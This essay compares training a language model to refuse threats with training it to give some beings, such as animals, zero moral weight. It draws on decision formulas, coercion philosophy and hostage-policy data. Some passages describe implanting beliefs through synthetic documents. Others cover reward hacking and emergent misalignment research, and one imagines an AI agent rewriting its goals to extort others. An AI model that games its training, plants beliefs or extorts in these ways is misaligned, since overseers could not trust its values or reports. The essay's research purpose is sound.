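# Training an AI to ignore threats versus training it to exclude classes of beings from concern

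## Two ways to teach a model to ignore suffering

A language model can learn from its training to care about suffering, and it will then give something up to prevent it. Anyone able to cause suffering can therefore pressure the model by threatening to do so unless it does what they want. A developer could reduce this pressure by changing how the model responds to threats or by changing whose suffering it takes into account. People might describe either change as teaching the model to ignore suffering, and the results can look the same in a single conversation.

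Suppose a model manages the accounts of a small firm. An extortionist writes that he has a thousand animals in a shed and will torment them unless the model sends him a password. The model refuses and alerts the firm and the police. Because the animals still matter to it, it also passes on anything in the message that might help them find the shed.

A model from another developer also refuses when sent the same message, but nothing follows the refusal. Its developer has trained it to give animals no weight, so a threat against a thousand of them has almost no effect on it. If the firm asks it the next day to help design a poultry shed, it will also ignore the birds' welfare.

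Here, saying that a model "cares" about the animals means only that their welfare affects its choices. What follows does not depend on whether the model feels anything.

### The two policies, stated exactly

Take an agent that adds up welfare. Write uᵢ(a) for the welfare of being i if the agent takes action a, and wᵢ for the weight the agent gives to that being. The agent picks the action with the highest total:

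V(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(a)

The formula is useful because it specifies what each kind of training would change, but nobody has shown that a language model computes such a sum.

Category exclusion sets wᵢ to zero for every member of some class of beings in every decision the model makes, whether or not anyone is making a threat.

The conditional threat-ignoring policy leaves all the weights alone. It alters one comparison, between conceding (doing what the threatener demands) and refusing. Let H(a) stand for the weighted harm that the threatener would inflict because the model refused and did a instead. The model then works in two steps:

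1. Among the actions that do not give the threatener what he wants, it finds the one with the highest V, counting the threatened harm in full. Call that action r.
2. It concedes, by some action c, only if V(c) is greater than V(r) + H(r). Adding H(r) back cancels the threatened harm.

Suppose the torment would reduce the thousand animals' welfare by 100 weighted units, and losing the password would reduce the firm's by 40. Alerting the police would take time and trouble equivalent to 5 units and cut the expected harm to the animals from 100 to 40. Suppose also that the extortionist keeps his word if he gets the password.

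| Action | Full sum | Animals' weights at zero | Threatened harm left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the password | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Refuse and do nothing more | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse and alert the police | −45 | −5 | −5 |

An ordinary compassionate agent uses the full sum, so it hands over the password (−40) rather than calling the police (−45). If the animals count for zero, the best option is to refuse and do nothing. The conditional policy uses the full sum in step 1, where calling the police (−45) beats doing nothing (−100). In step 2 it leaves out the threatened harm, so calling the police (−5) beats handing over the password (−40). The model therefore refuses and calls the police.

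The two steps matter because a cruder rule, which dropped the threatened harm from every calculation, would rank inaction (0) above the alert (−5). While the threat lasted, a model following that rule would treat the animals exactly as a model with category exclusion does. Under the two-step rule, the model can warn the firm, help find the shed, try to talk the man down and arrange care for any animals he has hurt, because none of these choices is a concession. It can even do what he asks if it had good enough reason to do so anyway, such as when he demands that the firm repair a broken fire alarm.

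The conditional policy depends on what counts as a threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes the threatened act as one that harms the target and that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in. The threatener would carry it out only because the prospect of it may change the target's choice. By contrast, a farmer who already keeps animals in miserable conditions because it is cheap might offer to stop for a fee. He would keep them that way even if there were no one to make the offer to, so their suffering is not leverage, and the conditional policy leaves the model free to pay him. Under category exclusion, a model trained not to care about animals would have no reason to pay.

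Threats are not always easy to identify. *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes extortion from trade by whether the proposed act would make the other party worse off than some "default option", and concedes that this notion is vague. Its example is a law that punishes people who fail to help in an emergency. The law is technically extortion against a pure egoist, whose default is to walk past, yet most people consider it legitimate. A developer who wants a model to ignore only threats therefore has to decide what the default is, at least in common cases. Excluding a class of beings from concern avoids this problem, but the developer must still define the class.

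### Three senses of "ignore"

The word "ignore" can describe three separate dispositions, and training could produce any one of them alone. A negotiator who ignores a threat does not give in to it. Someone who ignores the interests of chickens gives those interests no value. A driver who ignores a warning light has either failed to notice it or noticed it and not told the passengers.

The conditional policy requires only that the model not concede to threats, and category exclusion requires only that it give a class of beings no weight, so neither requires the model to keep silent about threats. A model that gives animals no weight can still describe the extortionist's message accurately when asked. A model that has learned never to mention threats might still concede to them, which is worse than conceding openly because the firm would not learn why the model gave away its password. Silence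 also defeats much of the purpose of the conditional policy, because a model that doesn't register a threat can't warn anyone about it.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions agents that follow an updateless decision theory, meaning roughly that they act on the policy that would have looked best before the evidence came in. Such an agent might disregard any evidence that makes a threat more credible. It can still read that evidence and could repeat it to the police, but it does not let the evidence change its answer to the demand. It therefore belongs with the negotiator, even though it seems not to notice the evidence.

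### Why anyone would want either policy

If the compassionate model hands over the password, the extortionist profits, and others may learn that they can get passwords by threatening to hurt animals. If it refuses and the extortionist has already committed to carrying out his threat, the animals suffer. He would have had little reason to threaten a model known to be indifferent, so a model's known compassion can cause some of the suffering it is meant to prevent.

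The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* lists strategic threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by humans with AI assistance, as possibly among the largest sources of expected suffering. The organisation works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale and makes this claim to explain its choice of research topics. The claim is a judgement about priorities and isn't based on measurements of how often such threats occur.

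In a forum comment about such futures, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether civilisations that hate suffering increase it on balance, mostly by giving others an incentive to threaten it, or decrease it by using their influence to prevent it. He guessed that mature civilisations decrease it. He thought immature ones probably supply a significant part of the incentive while having almost no influence, and that sane ones would add very little incentive. He said he had not thought about the issue very much. Later in the same discussion he sounded more pessimistic, writing that almost all risks of this kind arise because some civilisations hate suffering. Another participant found it just as plausible that such civilisations reduce total suffering, and preferred to wait until someone understood the question better.

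Christiano's comment is a guess about civilisations, so developers can't use it to decide how to train a model. But he does distinguish how strongly an agent objects to suffering from how much it rewards people for threatening to cause it. He also suggested that, for someone concerned mainly with suffering, spreading strong commitments to resist extortion might be somewhat better than spreading concern for suffering. The conditional policy is meant to combine that commitment with concern for suffering. Category exclusion also removes the incentive to threaten, but the agent then stops using its influence on the animals' behalf, and Christiano guesses that this influence is what makes mature civilisations a net good.

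Philosophers were discussing both kinds of case long before language models. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom controls the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The victim can escape this control by becoming a "threat-ignorer", someone who visibly never gives in. In another case, which Parfit takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a while, and the robber sees that threats have become pointless. But the man also burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. The parallel with category exclusion is loose, since a model that gives animals no weight is not deranged. Still, the drug protects the man by changing how he treats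 the things he values, and that change affects more than his response to the robber.

Parfit's main point also counts against the threat-ignorer. The man with the bomb carelessly demands a coconut, the threat-ignorer refuses as he always does, and both die. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it. His opponent, David Gauthier, held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition worth having. Whoever is right about rationality, a model on the conditional policy will sometimes refuse a man who means his threat, and the animals in the shed will suffer because of a policy meant to reduce the number of such sheds.

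### Threats that nobody sends

An acausal threat is a supposed threat from an agent that has no communication with its target. The idea comes from acausal trade, which the EA Forum's *Acausal trade* entry defines as speculative cooperation between agents who can't affect or contact each other but can predict each other's decisions well enough to act for mutual benefit. In an acausal threat, the target works out that some distant or future agent would harm someone unless the target behaved in a certain way, and feels pressured as if the agent had threatened it directly.

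A compassionate agent is vulnerable here because its concern can extend beyond the beings it can meet. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* entry points out that people commonly care about strangers in distant countries, the long dead, and even things that may not exist. An agent with similar concerns could end up reasoning about victims anywhere.

The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical future superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post for readers distressed by such ideas, quotes a 2014 statement by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on why the threat fails. He argues that once the superintelligence exists, it can no longer change what people did before, so punishing them would use up resources and gain nothing. This argument relies on causal decision theory, which judges an act by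 what it brings about, and Yudkowsky grants that it may not hold under rival theories. His other arguments do not depend on causal decision theory. For the threat to work, the two sides would need detailed knowledge of each other, which he thought nobody on Earth had. A blackmailer would also much rather have its target believe in the punishment than use resources to carry it out.

These arguments are about humans. A commenter under the post accepts that humans are probably safe but worries about what happens once advanced AI exists, when the argument from human limitations no longer applies. There is no experimental evidence on this, and acausal threats against AI systems remain speculation. If they are possible, the conditional policy covers them in theory, since H(a) includes any harm, announced or not, that someone would inflict because of a refusal. The case for refusing may even be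 stronger than usual. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that if the threatener acts on a prediction, a disposition to refuse can prevent the threat from arising.

The post gives the most serious defence of not noticing threats. It argues that if acausal extortion works at all, thinking about it probably makes a person more vulnerable, so it is sensible to think about something else. This is good advice for a worried human but harder to apply to a model, because anyone can put the argument in a prompt, and a model that has never considered it has no settled answer to give.

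### Fine-tuning and synthetic documents

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In its simplest form, each example pairs an input with a desired output. For instance, Oesterheld and colleagues describe making a model terse by training it on pairs such as a question about who was US president before Clinton and the answer "Bush Sr." The training adjusts the model's internal parameters to make such outputs more likely, and the developer hopes that the model will also be terse when answering questions outside the set.

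The training examples for these policies would be dialogues. A dialogue in which the extortionist makes his demand and the model declines to send the password fits both policies, so the model can't learn from it which one to follow. To teach the conditional policy, the developer also needs dialogues in which the model refuses and then gets help, and others in which animals are in danger, nobody is demanding anything, and the model goes out of its way to help them. To teach category exclusion, the developer needs dialogues with no threat in which the model disregards the animals. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains both policies and compares them. Oesterheld and colleagues come close with their work on GPT-3.5, now an old model, but they were training it to treat a threat to burn money like a threat to do real harm, not to refuse more often.

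Synthetic documents work less directly. The developer trains the model on many documents that take some claim for granted. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a language model writes news articles, textbook passages, scripts and commentary that all assume a chosen fact. For each of 25 comparison models, the researchers generated 10,000 such documents about a single fact and trained the model on them in one pass. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), the documents strengthen the resulting belief mostly by agreeing with one another and reinforcing the claim directly, and looking realistic matters much less.

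The claim can be about the world, the model's own situation (such as its training), or how AI systems behave. *Social Priors* (2026) uses these three categories to sort earlier attempts to implant beliefs. A developer could write documents in which AI assistants are well known for refusing extortionists' demands and then rescuing the hostages, or documents in which everyone agrees that animals don't matter morally.

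It is less clear whether a belief acquired this way would hold up against an extortionist. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* also tests a lighter method, in which a list in the prompt switches the belief on. Models using that method gave way when a user pushed back over several turns, while models with the ordinary document training held out better. The beliefs were factual and the pressure was argument, so the result carries over only as a warning, though an extortionist would also push back over several turns.

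### Personas and self-concept

Training a model on a narrow set of examples can change more than the behaviour in those examples. One explanation is that training affects the model's persona, the character it presents, which predicts its behaviour across many situations. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* loosely defines personas as collections of correlated propensities. The traits are correlated because they occurred together in the text on which the model first trained. On this view, later training mostly recombines characters the model has already learned, so reinforcing one trait can also strengthen others that usually accompany it, including traits that no example displayed. The agenda presents this as a promising way to think about models but does not claim to have established it.

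*Social Priors* collects results in which training models on insecure computer code, or on harmless ways of gaming a test, led them to misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. If personas explain these results, it matters what kind of character the training dialogues suggest. A reader would expect someone who won't pay ransoms to behave differently in other situations from someone who doesn't care about animals at all.

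To find out whether training has changed the model's character, a researcher needs a measure of its self-concept, which here means what the model says and implies about its own character and values, whether or not it has an inner life. The researcher repeatedly asks the model what it values, whose suffering counts and what it would refuse to do, both before and after the training. The researcher also looks at how the model behaves in situations far from the training examples, such as whether it mentions the birds when someone asks for help with a poultry shed. *Social Priors* notes that a model's own values can leak silently into its answers, so this second kind of evidence can appear even when nobody asks for it. Comparison with a copy of the model given the same amount of training on unrelated dialogues shows how much would have changed anyway.

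The self-descriptions are easier to collect, but they can mislead when used alone. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking, which is scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is marked, as acceptable. They hoped that a model which saw nothing wrong with reward hacking could later learn to do it without becoming misaligned in other ways. The models came to describe reward hacking favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it. In the same setting, changing the instructions during the later training to permit reward hacking did prevent the broader misalignment.

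Jose and Stastny did not test compassion or threats, so their result is not direct evidence about either policy. It does suggest caution about measurement. A model just trained on the conditional policy might say that it still cares about animals, but a researcher would have to check what it does about the poultry shed before believing it.

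## The case for a rule about threats

The strongest case for the conditional policy is that threateners who know about it have no reason to threaten the model, so the animals become safer and the model still cares about them as much. Whether that works in practice depends mostly on what the threatener stands to lose and what he believes about the model.

### When a threat pays

Suppose a threatener gains D if the target concedes, and pays a cost c to carry out the threat if the target refuses. Let p be the concession rate, the share of such threats to which the target gives in. Suppose also that the threatener always does what he said he would, and that sending the threat is free. On average, each threat then earns him

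pD − (1 − p)c

which is above zero only if

p > c/(c + D)

With c = 1 and D = 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so a model facing this threatener has to refuse more than ten threats in eleven, though not every one.

| Concession rate | Threatener's average gain per threat | Share of threats he carries out |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | 100% |
| 5% | −0.45 | 95% |
| 15% | +0.65 | 85% |
| 50% | +4.50 | 50% |
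| 100% | +10.00 | 0% |

If a model concedes to 0% or 5% of threats, a well-informed threatener sends none and so has none to carry out. Concession rates just above the threshold are the dangerous ones. A model that concedes 15% of the time still attracts threats, and the threatener carries out 85% of them. This is worse for the animals than a model that always gives in, provided the threatener keeps his word. Training that makes a model firmer without lowering its concession rate below the threshold could therefore increase suffering.

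The threshold falls as the threatener loses less by carrying out the threat. At c = 0.1 it is about 1%. A bluffer, who never intends to carry out the threat, avoids that loss and profits from any concession rate above zero. In real life, the threatener also loses some amount m by sending the threat, which raises the threshold to (c + m)/(c + D), but m is almost zero for a message to a language model.

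Because messages are easy to send, an extortionist can also make the same threat in a hundred new conversations and carry it out only if every attempt fails. If the model concedes 1% of the time, independently in each conversation, he has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 9%, the model could concede in only about one conversation in a thousand. Real conversations are not independent, and an extortionist who finds a wording that works will presumably reuse it.

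Increasing what the threatener stands to lose has the opposite effect. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice has a button that would destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost to her of $500, and she demands $1,000. Her threshold is one third. If Bob also has a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money, and is certain to press it if she presses hers, her cost rises to $2,500 and her threshold to about 71%. Bob could then give in to most such threats and still be a bad target. The conditional policy leaves the model with a reason to increase the extortionist's losses, since helping the police catch the extortionist also helps the animals. A model that gives the animals no weight lacks that reason, though it might still call the police for the firm's sake.

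Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat usually brings the threatener nothing. Schelling, from whom Parfit took the case of the robber, treated this as the distinguishing feature of a threat. The threatener says he will do something he would prefer not to do when the time comes, so to be believed he needs a way to bind himself or a reputation to protect. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, observes that kidnappers who have to carry out a threat to prove their power have often failed already. Most kidnappers are believed because earlier kidnappers did what they said.

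The argument can fail when carrying out a threat builds the threatener's reputation. If the resulting fear and respect are worth R to him in the future, his net loss is c − R. With c = 1 and R = 0.5, the threshold drops to about 5%. If R is larger than c, he gains by hurting the animals even when he is certain the model will refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* guesses that a reputation for making threats hurts the threatener more often than it helps him, because others stop cooperating with him, but calls the question far from clear. Part of R comes from other targets who might give in later, so one model's refusal deters threats more when other targets also refuse.

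### Telling a threat from a warning or an offer

The policy helps only if it picks out the right cases. Philosophers usually identify a threat by comparing what someone proposes with a baseline of how things would otherwise go. Robert Nozick set out this approach in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, he held, roughly, that A coerces B if A credibly announces a consequence that makes some action less attractive to B, and B avoids the action partly for that reason.

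Threats and ordinary offers have the same form, so telling them apart requires a baseline of what normally happens. A robber will hurt a passer-by if she keeps her valuables. People normally keep their valuables and come to no harm, so his proposal leaves her worse off than the baseline and is a threat. A salesman will withhold a holiday from a customer who doesn't pay, but people don't normally get free holidays, so he is only making an offer.

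Messages to the firm's model can be sorted in the same way:

- The extortionist will torment the animals in his shed unless he gets the password. If there were nobody to put pressure on, he would leave them alone. This is a threat.
- A vet writes that the fans in the firm's poultry shed are failing and that the birds will suffocate unless the firm pays for a repair. She is reporting a danger that she did not create, so this is a warning.
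- A sanctuary will take fifty old hens if the firm pays for their transport. If the firm declines, the hens stay where they are. This is an offer.
- The farmer described earlier would stop crowding his pigs for a fee. This is harm that would happen anyway.

The conditional policy applies only to the extortionist. In the cases of the vet, the sanctuary and the farmer, the model weighs the animals' welfare as usual and may well advise the firm to pay.

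A warning can also inform someone of a threat. In one of Anderson's examples, N plans to beat M up if M does a certain thing, and L, who has no part in the plan, warns M. L has done M a favour. But if N made the plan in order to control M, the harm is still leverage, even if L is honest. Under the policy, a model's response therefore has to depend on who would cause the harm and why, regardless of who sent the message. An extortionist could also pose as a messenger, and how well a model can detect this is a separate, empirical question.

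In Nozick's best-known hard case, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to spare him if he does some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is what morally ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat. Alan Wertheimer, who wrote the standard book on coercion, asks whether the proposal would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be.

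These philosophers mostly wanted to know when someone acts unfreely or suffers a wrong. A developer who wants to deter threats needs to know instead whether the harm depends on the hope of a concession, and a moral baseline would give the wrong answer about the farmer. His pigs ought not to be suffering, so his proposal would count as a threat and the model would refuse to pay. Refusing would deter nothing and would leave the pigs crowded.

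Using what usually happens as the baseline also has problems. *Coercion* (2026), a university lecture handout, reports Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making a poorer offer. People could also exploit this baseline. A man could buy a thousand animals in spring, mistreat them all summer, and offer in autumn to stop for a fee. By then the mistreatment is what usually happens, so his proposal would count as an offer. David Zimmerman's proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, comes closer to what the policy needs. He would compare the proposal with what the recipient would face if the proposer had not interfered. For the animals, the test is whether the man would have mistreated them if he had never expected anyone to pay. By that test he is an extortionist, even though the mistreatment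 began before he asked for money, and the farmer is not.

### Refusing without ceasing to care

People already expect this combination of firmness and concern from hostage negotiators. A negotiator who won't pay a ransom can still spend weeks trying to get the hostages out alive, and people don't take her refusal to mean that she doesn't care about them.

*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a RAND Corporation paper, describes a good example. In 1971 urban guerrillas in Turkey kidnapped four American airmen and demanded $400,000 and the broadcast of a manifesto. Turkey was willing only to broadcast a summary, and the United States supported that position. American embassy officials still worked with the press, partly to reach the kidnappers indirectly, because they did not think that making no concessions meant saying nothing. Eventually the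 kidnappers, fearing that they were about to be surrounded, let the airmen go and fled. The episode shows officials refusing a demand while still working on behalf of the hostages, though it doesn't prove that refusing works.

Even people who believe in the rule think it has limits. Jenkins thinks the American government should not pay ransoms, but he has worked on cases in which private parties paid, and according to his paper's foreword he sees no contradiction. A family pays once, for one person, while a government's answer becomes known and affects the next kidnapper's plans. A widely used model is more like the government, because it gives roughly the same answers to everyone who writes to it.

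The policy also does very little harm to potential victims in ordinary life. Suppose a model has a million conversations, animals come up in ten thousand of them, and ten contain a threat to hurt animals. The conditional policy changes the model's behavior in those ten, while category exclusion could change its advice in all ten thousand.

Christiano tentatively favoured spreading commitments to resist extortion over spreading concern for suffering. In the same forum comment, he called reducing civilisation's vulnerability to extortion the best direct intervention he could think of against extreme suffering, though he did not think the work was urgent. He thought making AI systems share human goals was far more time-sensitive, unless a failure there locked in a mistaken view of how to respond to threats. He also thought studying the problem looked better than any direct intervention then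 known.

He gave no model for preferring commitments over concern, but the threshold suggests one. Someone who comes to care more about suffering has more to lose when an extortionist threatens to cause it, so their concession rate probably rises. A commitment to refuse lowers that rate. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that people who disapprove of extortion itself help protect even those with unusual values, which people who object only to the particular harm threatened do not. For example, someone who cares about insects can't count on public outrage at a threat against insects, but the public might still be outraged by the extortion.

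### What hostage policies have achieved

Governments have tried something like the conditional policy for decades, and researchers have tried to measure whether it deters anyone. The main example is the United States, though the label "no concessions" is too broad for its policy. *Biden's Hostage Diplomacy, Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the United States bans only ransoms to designated terrorist organisations, although most Americans and some policy researchers assume the rule is general.

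The best evidence for deterrence comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They compared kidnappings across groups of countries that conceded more or less often, using a statistical model that detects when the rate of kidnapping shifts. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in winning concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013.

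Other researchers found no such effect. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken, among 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001. The United States, which refuses to pay, had the most, with 225. Italy had 148, France 143 and Britain 137. Jenkins describes a study from West Point, the American military academy, which concluded that nationality seems to affect what happens to hostages but not who is taken, because kidnappers often take whoever is within reach.

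These totals also reflect how many people from each country travel to dangerous places and how much the kidnappers hate that country's government, so they are inconclusive. Jenkins adds that terrorist kidnappings of Americans are rare, about eight a year between 1970 and 2016, so any effect of policy is hard to see. He thinks someone still has to reconcile the conflicting results.

The countries that refuse have also not refused every time. Jenkins reports from Brandt and colleagues' data that between 2001 and 2013 someone made a concession in 10.7% of the cases involving Americans, compared with 23.8% for the countries that reportedly pay. Nobody knows the real values of c and D for a terrorist group, but with the illustrative threshold of 9%, both rates would be high enough to make kidnapping worthwhile. These studies may therefore be comparing weaker and stronger incentives to kidnap,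 and may provide little evidence about a target that never concedes.

When Argentina's government refused to deal with kidnappers in the 1970s, the guerrillas turned to companies, whose ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Jenkins calls this diversion. If extortionists likewise give up on a model that ignores threats and turn to one that gives in, the developer has protected its own users, but the animals are no safer. Jenkins also concludes that catching and punishing kidnappers does the most to reduce kidnapping, even in the United States, where families routinely pay. In the terms used above, raising c may matter more than lowering p, which counts in favour of a policy that leaves the model disposed to help the police.

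### When deterrence fails

Jenkins gives three reasons why kidnappers might ignore a policy of refusal, and each applies to threats against a model.

They may not know about it. He counts 18 of 356 kidnappings of Americans as the work of remote tribal groups or of individuals, some of them mentally impaired, who probably did not understand American policy. Criminals who do know about a policy may ignore it. In 2025, Britain announced a ban on ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Jamie MacColl, a researcher quoted in RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025), doubted that the ban would deter attackers, because he thought most were opportunists who don't choose their victims carefully. He thought only a full ban would make them take notice. A year later, PYMNTS's *Governments Weigh Ransomware Payment Bans as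 Hackers Grow Bolder* (2026) still described the ban as planned, so his prediction has not yet been tested.

Kidnappers may know the policy and not believe it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. Some hostages came home, and kidnappers took more. A developer has an advantage over a government here, because an extortionist can test a model before he threatens anyone. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions an argument that being predictable helps a target, because the threatener can then see its commitment to refuse. But the essay finds no clear solution even when both sides can predict each other perfectly. The threatener might visibly commit himself first, and a target that foresees this might give in. A model that works out its best response afresh each time is more vulnerable to this than one with a settled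 policy of refusing. Testing may also help an extortionist find wording that makes the model give in.

Jenkins considers terrorists' indifference to concessions the most important reason. They take hostages for publicity, as shields against bombing, or to provoke a crisis, none of which requires a concession. Some make demands they expect a government to refuse so they can kill the hostages and blame the government. Someone who enjoys hurting animals, or wants to embarrass an AI company by showing what its model "let" him do, likewise cares little how often the model concedes.

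### The threats that are carried out

The main objection to the conditional policy is that some threateners go ahead when the target refuses, as in Parfit's coconut case. Hostage cases show how serious this is. In March 1973, the group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum. Asked about one of the group's demands at a press conference, President Nixon said the United States would not give in to blackmail. Hours after the kidnappers heard this, they killed two Americans and a Belgian.

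According to New America, 81% of jihadist groups' hostages from European Union countries other than Britain went free, compared with 33% of British hostages and 25% of Americans. Hostility to Britain and the United States probably explains part of the gap, but New America also blames their refusal to pay ransoms. Good Authority, a political science site, calls concessions the most common and reliable way to recover hostages. Anyone who defends refusal has to accept that paying usually works better for the person already in captivity.

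The case for a rule of refusing threats depends on how many threats it deters. In the first section's example, handing over the password led to 40 units of harm, and refusing while calling the police led to 45. Suppose a model that always gives in attracts 100 such threats a year, for a total of 4,000 units. A model that always refuses would lead to less harm if it attracted 88 or fewer, so it has to deter only 12 of the 100. But these figures count the firm's losses as well as the harm to the animals. If every extortionist kept his word, the animals would be safest with the model that gives in, unless refusal deterred every threat.

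That result is uncomfortable for a policy meant to preserve concern for animals, and it depends on the model being able to pay everyone. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers several extortionists threatening the same target at once. No target can satisfy them all, so some threats will probably be carried out however much it pays. Paying can also attract new extortionists. In the 1790s, according to War on the Rocks, Congress sent $1 million to free ships and crews from Algerian pirates, and pirates from Tripoli then demanded money too. Pirates took another 700 Americans over the next twenty years. We can't know how many they would have taken if Congress had refused, but an agent that pays whenever it can will encourage people to threaten it and will eventually face a demand it can't meet.

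An exception for very large threats would encourage extortionists to make them, even though it seems humane. For example, if the model refused when an extortionist threatened a thousand animals but conceded when he threatened a million, anyone who knew about the exception would threaten a million, whether or not he had them. A developer could keep the exception secret, though extortionists might find it by testing. The developer could also leave such cases to a person, who could check whether the animals exist, but the incentive to make large threats would remain.

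Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier (2024), in *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings*, compare the choice facing a government to the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The comparison makes the policy look slightly better than it is, because the trolley problem specifies how many people would be saved, while a developer has to estimate how many animals its policy will save from threats that never happen. If most people who would threaten a model can learn its policy and want something from it, the estimate should favour refusing. If many of them are careless or cruel, or would benefit from a reputation for carrying out threats, the policy allows real suffering while adding little safety, and a developer has more reason to look for a way to direct threats at something harmless.

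## The case for excluding classes of beings

The conditional policy of ignoring threats works only if the model can recognise leverage. This can be hard, as with the man who buys animals in spring so that he can get paid to relieve their suffering in autumn. Under category exclusion, the model doesn't need to make this judgement. If it gives hens no weight, a threat to hens gives it no reason to concede, whatever the sender's motives.

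Nobody seems to have published a defence of training a model to exclude classes of beings from concern as protection against threats, so the case has to be reconstructed from related arguments. In the closest of these, a 2017 note on advanced AI design called *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky argues that an early system should not contain a full description of human values, especially the parts that identify outcomes worse than death. An error that reversed the system's goals would make it pursue those outcomes, and they would also be an extortionist's most effective threat. But Yudkowsky leaves out outcomes rather than beings. His system would also still avoid most harm because it would avoid any large effect its operators had not approved, a safeguard that a model giving hens no weight lacks.

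Other writers have doubted that wider concern always helps, though mostly for reasons unrelated to threats. Vinding, in *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*, quotes Brian Tomasik's observation that most people who care about wild animals want to preserve their habitats, partly because they pay too little attention to how much the animals suffer there. *Factors of extortion scenarios* does address threats, noting that spreading your values makes extortionists more likely to target them. It counts this as a possible drawback of moral advocacy but doesn't suggest that anyone should stop caring.

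### What a weight of zero achieves

An extortionist who learns that a model ignores threats can pose as a vet. He writes that the fans at a nearby sanctuary have failed and that the hens will suffocate unless the firm pays for repairs. A model trained to ignore threats has to work out whether he broke the fans himself. A model trained to give hens no weight refuses to pay either way, so posing as a vet doesn't help him.

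Some threats are harder to recognise because they involve no lie. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* describes groups that could modify themselves, or make binding commitments, to produce things that others regard as bad unless the others hand over resources. Suppose an AI agent rewrites its own goals so that it wants hens to suffer, and then offers to stop for a fee. It would now hurt them even if nobody could pay, so anyone who looked only at its present goals would mistake the threat for ordinary harm, like a farmer's, that would happen anyway. A model trained to ignore threats would have to know why the agent rewrote its goals, while a model trained to exclude hens from concern would not need that information.

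Acausal threats involve no message that the model can examine. Under the conditional policy, the model has to decide whether some distant agent would harm someone because the model refused, and it could get that reasoning wrong. If the model gives the supposed victims zero weight, it can skip the reasoning, because harm to them counts for nothing regardless of how many there are or how likely the harm is.

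Excluding a class of beings works only if the model gives them exactly zero weight. In the first section's example, tormenting a thousand animals counted as 100 units of harm, or 0.1 each, and losing the password counted as 40. If the only alternative is to refuse and do nothing, an ordinary compassionate model hands over the password once the threat covers more than 400 animals. A model that gives each animal a thousandth of that weight hands it over once the threat covers more than 400,000. Someone keeping animals in a shed couldn't threaten that many, but someone who can run simulated animals on a computer, and add as many as they like, perhaps could.

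Excluding classes of beings also gives the model a simpler question to answer in most cases. It is easier to tell that a hen is not a person than to judge an extortionist's motives, which the model can't observe directly. The developer therefore doesn't need training dialogues in which the same hens face the same danger and only the sender's reasons differ.

A milder rule would rank classes of beings without excluding any. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes a ranking that puts minimising the number of humans harmed first, then animals, then robots. The justification for this ranking comes from moral psychology and philosophy and doesn't involve threats. An agent that followed it would never harm a person to save animals, however many animals an extortionist threatened. But the ranking doesn't cover money or passwords, so the extortionist could still demand those, and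 only giving the threatened beings zero weight would prevent that.

### How models already weigh animals

A defender of exclusion might add that models already discount animals heavily, so the training would only complete an existing tendency. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence in *Speciesism in AI*. They assembled 1,003 statements that express speciesism (discrimination based on species), such as a remark about how soft a pigskin jacket is. Seventeen models classified each statement as speciesist or not, and separately as morally wrong or acceptable. On average, the models recognised 86% as speciesist but judged only 34% wrong. This still falls far short of indifference, because a model that accepts leather jackets may object to torturing animals.

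In another test, seven models chose which of two sinking boats to save. They nearly always saved one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than adults or children had shown in earlier research. A model that gave each pig slightly less than a hundredth of a person's moral weight would make the same choice, so this doesn't show that the models give pigs no weight either.

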